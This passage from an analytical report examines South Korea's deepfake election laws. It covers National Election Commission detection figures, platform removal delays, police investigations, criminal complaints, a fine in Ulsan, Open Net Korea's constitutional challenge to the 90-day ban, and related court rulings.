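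A presidential race may also encourage people to repost the same deepfakes. The 2024 election was nationwide too, but each constituency had different candidates. A deepfake picture of Lee Jae-myung in prison interested voters everywhere, so more people had a reason to repost it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2026 local elections, with separate races for governors, mayors and council seats, produced nearly the same total. Tools had improved again by then, which may have made up for each race's smaller audience.

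A change in the NEC's standard could also have increased the total. Officials applied a low threshold in April 2025. If they read the law more narrowly in 2024, when it was only weeks old, they would have requested the deletion of some posts in 2025 that they would have left alone a year earlier. There is no direct evidence that they read it more narrowly in 2024.

Much of the increase is probably real. For search effort alone to explain it, the NEC would have had to miss more than 96 per cent of the posts in 2024 that its 2025 operation would have caught, which is hard to believe because it had a task force looking for deepfakes during the 2024 campaign. But 27-fold is a poor estimate of how much the supply of fakes grew, because the search effort, the amount of copying and perhaps the standard for what counted all changed at the same time. To separate these effects, someone would have to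 run the same search on the same platforms at each election.

### Deepfakes among other illegal posts

Deepfakes are a small share of the illegal election material that the NEC finds online. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports figures that the commission gave to Jung Hee-yong, a PPP lawmaker. Across the presidential and local elections of 2022, the 2024 general election and the 2025 presidential election, 10,898 of 251,379 illegal posts were deepfakes, or 4.3 per cent. Posts that broke the rules on publishing opinion polls made up 70 per cent, at 176,226. Another 33,890 posts spread false information, and 14,044 slandered candidates.

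The deepfake figure is the sum of 388 and 10,510, so it includes nothing from the 2022 elections, when the ban did not exist. The 4.3 per cent share is therefore too low for 2025 alone. Subtracting the roughly 73,000 illegal posts of 2024 leaves about 178,000 for the other three elections. Even if all of these were from 2025, deepfakes would have been about 6 per cent of that year's total. Because some were from 2022, the true share must be higher, provided both sets of figures use the same definitions.

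Most of the deepfakes were on sites other than YouTube and TikTok, which is surprising because many of the best-known fakes appeared on those two. The NEC recorded only 2,503 illegal posts on YouTube and 1,483 on TikTok across all four elections and all kinds of violation. Even if all of them were deepfakes, more than 6,900 deepfakes must have been elsewhere, most likely on Facebook, Instagram, X, and the blogs and communities of Korean portals. A YouTube video can reach many more people than a post on a community board, so the number of posts is a poor guide to where voters saw fakes.

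### Posts that stayed online

Platforms removed most of the posts, though often slowly. Of the 251,379 posts, 11,105 were still online when the NEC supplied its figures, some of them nearly four years after they appeared. Three foreign companies accounted for almost nine-tenths of them:

| Platform | Posts still online | Reported share not deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 8,338 | 9.5% |
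| X | 1,374 | 10.3% |
| YouTube | 202 | 7% |

Dividing the number of posts still online by the number found on each platform gives slightly higher percentages than the NEC's, so the NEC may have used a different base. The platforms rank in the same order either way.

Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and foreign platforms took 13.6 days. The campaign lasted 22 days, so at the foreign average, a post that the NEC reported after about 20 May 2025 would have stayed up past the election. These averages may overstate the typical delay, because a few posts that stayed up for months would raise them even if companies removed most posts within days.

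These figures cover every kind of illegal post, and neither Jung nor the NEC appears to have published separate figures for deepfakes. Platforms may act faster on a deepfake than on an illegal poll report if the video also breaks their own rules, or slower if they regard it as satire. Jung used the figures to argue for stricter obligations on foreign platforms. They support the complaint that foreign companies are slower to act, but they don't establish that thousands of deepfakes from 2025 are still online.

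### Why the police totals are different

By 5 June 2025, the police had identified 2,565 people suspected of election crimes of all kinds in connection with the presidential election, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Crack Down on 2,565 Election Law Violators* (2025). Nearly three-quarters of them, 1,907 people, were suspected of damaging banners and posters. Another 137 were suspected of election violence, and 189 of spreading false information, a category that includes lies told without AI.

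The total was 85.5 per cent higher than at the same point after the 2022 presidential election. The police attributed the increase to vandalism and violence in the tense months after martial law, so it is not evidence of a surge in deepfakes.

Much later, Choi Ki-cheol (2026) reported in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* that police had investigated 26 people for illegal electioneering with deepfakes in the 2025 election and referred three of them to prosecutors. That is one person investigated for about every 400 deletion requests. One person can make many posts, and the NEC usually asks for deletion without asking for an investigation, so the gap does not measure police failure.

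The police investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the 2026 local elections and referred 26. The number investigated more than tripled from 2025, although the NEC's total was probably only slightly higher. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the fakes were worse, because local elections have many more candidates who might complain about a rival, and the police had also stepped up their work on election crime.

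Police totals also depend on the date of the count. By election day in 2026 the police had caught only 51 people over deepfakes, in 32 cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* (2026). Sixteen of the cases involved video, 15 involved still images and one involved a voice. The other 36 people came under investigation in the following six months, before the time limit for prosecuting most election crimes ran out.

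## Complaints, investigations and court rulings

No court appears to have convicted anyone of breaking the 90-day ban during the 2025 presidential campaign. Lee Jae-myung's campaign, the Democratic Party and the NEC all filed criminal complaints over deepfakes that spring, but none has led to a publicly reported verdict. The only recorded conviction for an election deepfake came from the 2026 local elections and was under a different provision.

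### The complaints of April and May 2025

Lee's campaign acted first. On 15 April 2025, while he was still seeking the Democratic Party's nomination, it announced 14 complaints against YouTubers over deepfake videos of him. Its staff went to the Seoul police the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung's Side Files Complaint Against YouTuber for 'Deepfake Distribution'*. The campaign said it had warned people the week before, but the videos had kept spreading.

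Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigating 14 People for Distributing Lee Jae Myung Deepfake Videos* reports that the acting head of the Seoul police gave a slightly larger figure on 21 April, saying the campaign had complained about 17 people in nine cases. Six cases, with 14 suspects, concerned deepfakes and went to a cyber investigation unit, so the "14 complaints" were probably 14 people. Neither the campaign nor the police said which articles of the election law applied. The campaign objected to false and defamatory content, which suggests the false-information offence, though the same videos could also have broken the ban.

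A week later, five weeks before the vote, the police still planned to question the complainants. The police now counted eight cases over deepfakes of Lee, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigating 97 Election Offenders*. On 2 June, the day before the election, the national police said they were investigating 30 people they had identified in deepfake election cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Crack Down on 2,100 for Presidential Election Violations*.

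Police later put the total at 26 people investigated and three referred to prosecutors. Officers may have dropped four suspects or moved them to another category. If the 26 include all 14 suspects from the Lee campaign's deepfake cases, the police did not refer at least 11 of them. There is no public account of what happened to each one.

The NEC filed its own complaint on 29 May, five days before the vote, accusing three YouTube channel operators of breaking the 90-day ban with the prison pictures and the synthetic newsreaders. According to Asia Business Daily, the NEC also suspected them of using personal social media accounts to post deepfakes that showed certain candidates in a bad light. Kim Myeong-hun reports that the commission had said in April it would file complaints against malicious distributors with a wide reach, a description that fits channels with many subscribers.

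No charge, dismissal or verdict involving the three has been reported. No published source identifies them as the three people whom police referred to prosecutors.

Prosecutors generally had until 3 December 2025 to bring charges, because the limitation period for most election crimes is six months from election day. It is probably too late to bring charges in any case that stalled. Trials can continue after that date, and national media might not cover a modest fine in a local court, so the lack of news doesn't prove that all the suspects escaped punishment.

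The Democratic Party's complaint against Park Soo-young, over his AI picture of the judge in Yoon's insurrection trial, has no reported outcome either. According to headlines collected by the OECD, the party accused him of publishing false information. That charge seems a poor fit, because the offence covers claims about candidates and their close families, and the judge was neither. The deepfake ban has no such limit, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the picture, which showed the judge eating pork, was meant to get a presidential candidate elected or defeated.

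### Three claims to be first

News reports have called three different cases the first under the deepfake law. Each was the first of its kind, under a different provision:

| Case | Provision | What it was the first of | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC complaint against three YouTube operators, 29 May 2025 | 90-day ban, Article 82-8(1) | NEC criminal complaints under the deepfake rules | None |
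| Penalties on two people in North Gyeongsang, December 2025 | Labelling duty, Article 82-8(2) | Administrative fines | 5 million won each |
| NEC complaint against a would-be district mayor in Ulsan, 9 February 2026 | Falsehood in an unlabelled deepfake, Article 250(4) | Complaints under the heavier false-information offence | Fine of 2 million won |

Korea JoongAng Daily's claim about the Ulsan complaint is too broad. Korean headlines from May 2025, collected in OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), had already called the complaint against the YouTubers the first since the law was made. A later OECD entry, *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation*, repeats the claim for the 2026 case, but its summary is machine-written and is weak evidence on this point.

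MLex's claim about the North Gyeongsang fines is fair if "enforcement" means a penalty, because the NEC's May 2025 complaint only asked others to investigate. A local election commission imposed the fines, which were half the legal maximum, because material about the June 2026 local elections lacked the required disclosures. The 90-day ban for those elections had not yet begun.

All three followed earlier criminal complaints over alleged election deepfakes. Lee's campaign had gone to the police six weeks before the NEC did, and the PPP had complained about the Yoon "confession" video in 2024.

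### The Ulsan fine

The man in the Ulsan case was seeking the Democratic Party's nomination for mayor of the city's Nam District. He posted a video styled as a news report, in which a newsreader with an AI-generated face and voice falsely said that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. He withdrew from the race on 23 February 2026, two weeks after the NEC's complaint.

On 3 December 2026 the Ulsan District Court announced that it had fined him 2 million won, according to Segye Ilbo's *"타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가"* (2026). The offence carries no minimum fine, and his fine was 4 per cent of the maximum.

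The fine was also low by the standards courts used before the deepfake provisions existed. The sentencing guidelines in the Supreme Court's *Crimes of Election* (2022) set an ordinary fine of 2 to 8 million won for a falsehood meant to win votes, or 700,000 to 3 million won with mitigation. For some election offences, the mitigating factors include withdrawing from the race, so his early exit may have helped him.

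The date of the video probably mattered more. The 90-day ban for the June 2026 elections began on 5 March, less than a month after the NEC's complaint. If he had posted the same video during the ban, he would have faced a minimum fine of 10 million won, five times his actual fine, even though the lie and its likely effect on voters would have been much the same.

Courts may not always apply that minimum, however. On 12 November 2026 the Suwon High Court upheld Lee Soo-jung's fine of 3 million won for her post about Lee Jae-myung's sons, as Park Se-yeol (2026) reported in *"이재명 아들 軍면제" 국힘 이수정 '허위글'…2심도 '피선거권 박탈' 형*. The Act sets a minimum fine of 5 million won for a falsehood meant to defeat a candidate. If the courts convicted her of that offence, as the facts suggest, they must have found grounds to go below the minimum, and a court could presumably do the same under the deepfake ban.

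Courts imposed heavier penalties for some false statements that did not involve deepfakes. In October 2026, a court in Andong fined a journalist 5 million won for a blog post written before the presidential election. The post claimed that Lee had admitted his father embezzled tobacco farmers' sales money, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"이재명, 부친 횡령 인정했다" 허위사실 공표한 언론인 벌금형* (2026). Financial News' *Yoon convicted in first trial over false election statements* (2026) reports that Yoon received a suspended prison term in July 2026 for false statements in his 2022 campaign. His side said it would appeal.

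These comparisons are rough, because the guidelines recommend higher fines for attacking a rival (5 to 10 million won in an ordinary case) than for boasting, and a president's lies reach far more voters than a district candidate's. Still, parliament created the heavier offence so that courts could punish lies in deepfakes more severely, and the court did not use that power in this case.

The fine is twice the level at which a winning candidate forfeits an election. The man had no seat to lose, but the fine may also have temporarily barred him from standing for office, as a fine of that size for an election crime does once it becomes final.

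### Open Net's challenge to the ban

Open Net Korea, a group that campaigns for free expression online, filed a constitutional complaint against the ban on 1 October 2025. The group objects that the ban applies regardless of truth, consent or labelling, and does not distinguish factual claims from opinions. People who share a clip face the same penalties as its maker.

Open Net Korea says the ban could cover reconstructions of real events for which no footage survives, mockery of candidates who behaved badly, illustrations of campaign promises, and campaign pictures edited to show better weather. The group says it could also apply to voters who use an invented face to speak because they fear retaliation.

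The improved weather is a good example for Open Net, because an AI-made blue sky can look real without deceiving anyone about anything that matters. Satire is only partly at risk, since an obvious cartoon falls outside the ban. The anonymous voter can still write under a pseudonym, so the ban blocks only one way of speaking anonymously. The reconstruction is the hardest example for Open Net to defend, because viewers could mistake even an accurate one for footage of the event.

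Open Net also argues that technology is only a means of expression and that the law should not punish people for their choice of tool. An older case lends this argument some support. In early 2024 a 70-year-old man handed out 300 leaflets around Gyeyang-gu in Incheon with Lee's face pasted onto a body in a blue prison uniform. A court fined him 1 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *70-Year-Old Fined for Distributing Fake Photo of Lee Jae-myung Wearing Prison Uniform*. The three YouTubers in the NEC's complaint allegedly posted much the same image, made with AI, and the minimum fine for that is ten times as high. A YouTube channel can reach more people than a leaflet, which might justify a higher penalty, but the provision applies equally to a clip that ten people saw.

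Open Net's main legal argument is that a narrower law would be enough. The false-information offence already punishes deceptive deepfakes, as the NEC said before parliament passed the ban. Open Net relies on Constitutional Court decisions from 2022 and 2023, which held that for political speech "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception". Under those decisions, parliament must choose the least restrictive means of protecting a fair election.

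The lawmakers' main answer was Jang Dong-hyeok's argument about definition, which, read generously, was about separating harmful fakes from harmless ones. Deciding whether a video is false during a campaign may take an official days, and one side will accuse the commission of bias. Under the ban, officials need only decide whether the clip is realistic, AI-made and meant for electioneering. But these questions can be difficult too. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depend on detection software because many AI videos are hard to tell from real footage by eye.

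In its April 2025 warning, the NEC said that falsehoods and slander can do candidates harm that is difficult to repair, keep voters from choosing well and distort the election result. These are good reasons to act quickly against lies, but they do little to justify making a truthful, labelled clip a crime.

An AI-generated picture spread quickly in May 2026, while Cho Kuk was running in a parliamentary by-election. It showed, from behind, a man who looked like Cho, wearing a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. People had viewed it thousands of times by the time it emerged that it was AI-generated, and Cho's campaign said it had not made it. A prosecutor would struggle to treat a made-up shopping trip as a serious falsehood, yet voters had seen a candidate doing something he may never have done. Supporters of the ban can argue that the false-information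 offence handles such pictures badly, though critics can reply that nobody was harmed.

The speed argument supports a ban in the last days of a campaign better than one lasting the full 90 days. A fake that appears on the eve of a vote may go unanswered, but one that appears ten weeks earlier leaves ample time to reply. The government would also have to explain why a label is enough on the 91st day before an election but not on the 90th. It could answer that people crop labels out when they repost clips. That is perhaps the best reason for going beyond labelling, but people do this outside the 90 days too.

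Some politicians oppose strict enforcement, saying that AI makes campaigning much cheaper and that nobody can realistically police everything supporters make of their own accord. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects the standards to become clearer as cases and rulings accumulate.

The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on Open Net's complaint. The ban stayed in force for the June 2026 local elections.

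### Two rulings on other election speech laws

On 11 December 2025 the Supreme Court decided a case about deletion requests that did not involve AI. Two days before the April 2020 general election, the Daejeon election commission asked the operator of Womad, an online community for women, to remove three posts. The commission relied on Article 110(2), which forbids insulting a region or a sex for electioneering in connection with a party, a candidate or a candidate's close family. The operator sued and lost in the Daejeon High Court.

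The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the insult itself must be directly about a party or candidate and capable of affecting that candidate's election, so an insult that merely appears in a post about politics is not enough.

One of the posts urged readers to vote against left-wing parties. The court accepted that this was electioneering, but found that its sexual insults were aimed at other people or did not demean either sex. Another post criticised the press for singling out two women from a long list of candidates with criminal records. The last condemned an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a campaign worker. The court found that neither of these posts was electioneering, although both concerned the campaign and appeared just before the vote.

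Open Net, which led the case, welcomes the decision in *Victory for Free Speech* (2026) as a check on the NEC's power and links it to its own criticism of the deepfake restrictions. It describes the posts as comments on media bias and violence against women, but leaves out the post closest to ordinary campaigning, which told people how to vote.

The ruling is relevant to the deepfake ban because Article 82-8, like the article at issue in the case, applies only to electioneering. It does not narrow the ban, because Article 82-8 does not require an insult. An operator asked to delete a mocking AI video of someone who is not running, such as the clip of Yoon weeping, could now cite the two posts that were found not to be electioneering. But the Womad case took more than five and a half years to reach this ruling, so a court challenge is of little use to someone who wants a post restored before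 the vote.

On 26 November 2026 the Constitutional Court struck down a former ban on distributing documents that could influence an election during the 180 days before it. The court found that the ban went further than necessary, and Open Net objects to the deepfake ban on the same principle. Segye Ilbo's *'과잉금지 원칙' 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다* (2026) notes that the decision concerned the law before its 2023 revision. The ruling does not directly affect the current version, which applies for 120 days.

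The decision helps Open Net because the old document rule, like the deepfake ban, restricted a whole form of political speech for a fixed period. But the government could distinguish the two, because the deepfake ban lasts half as long and covers only realistic AI material. A voter who cannot post a synthetic video can still publish a real one or write the same message as text, so the court may see the ban as a much smaller burden than a six-month ban on documents. It could also strike down the deepfake ban despite the shorter period, because the ban applies to true and false content alike.
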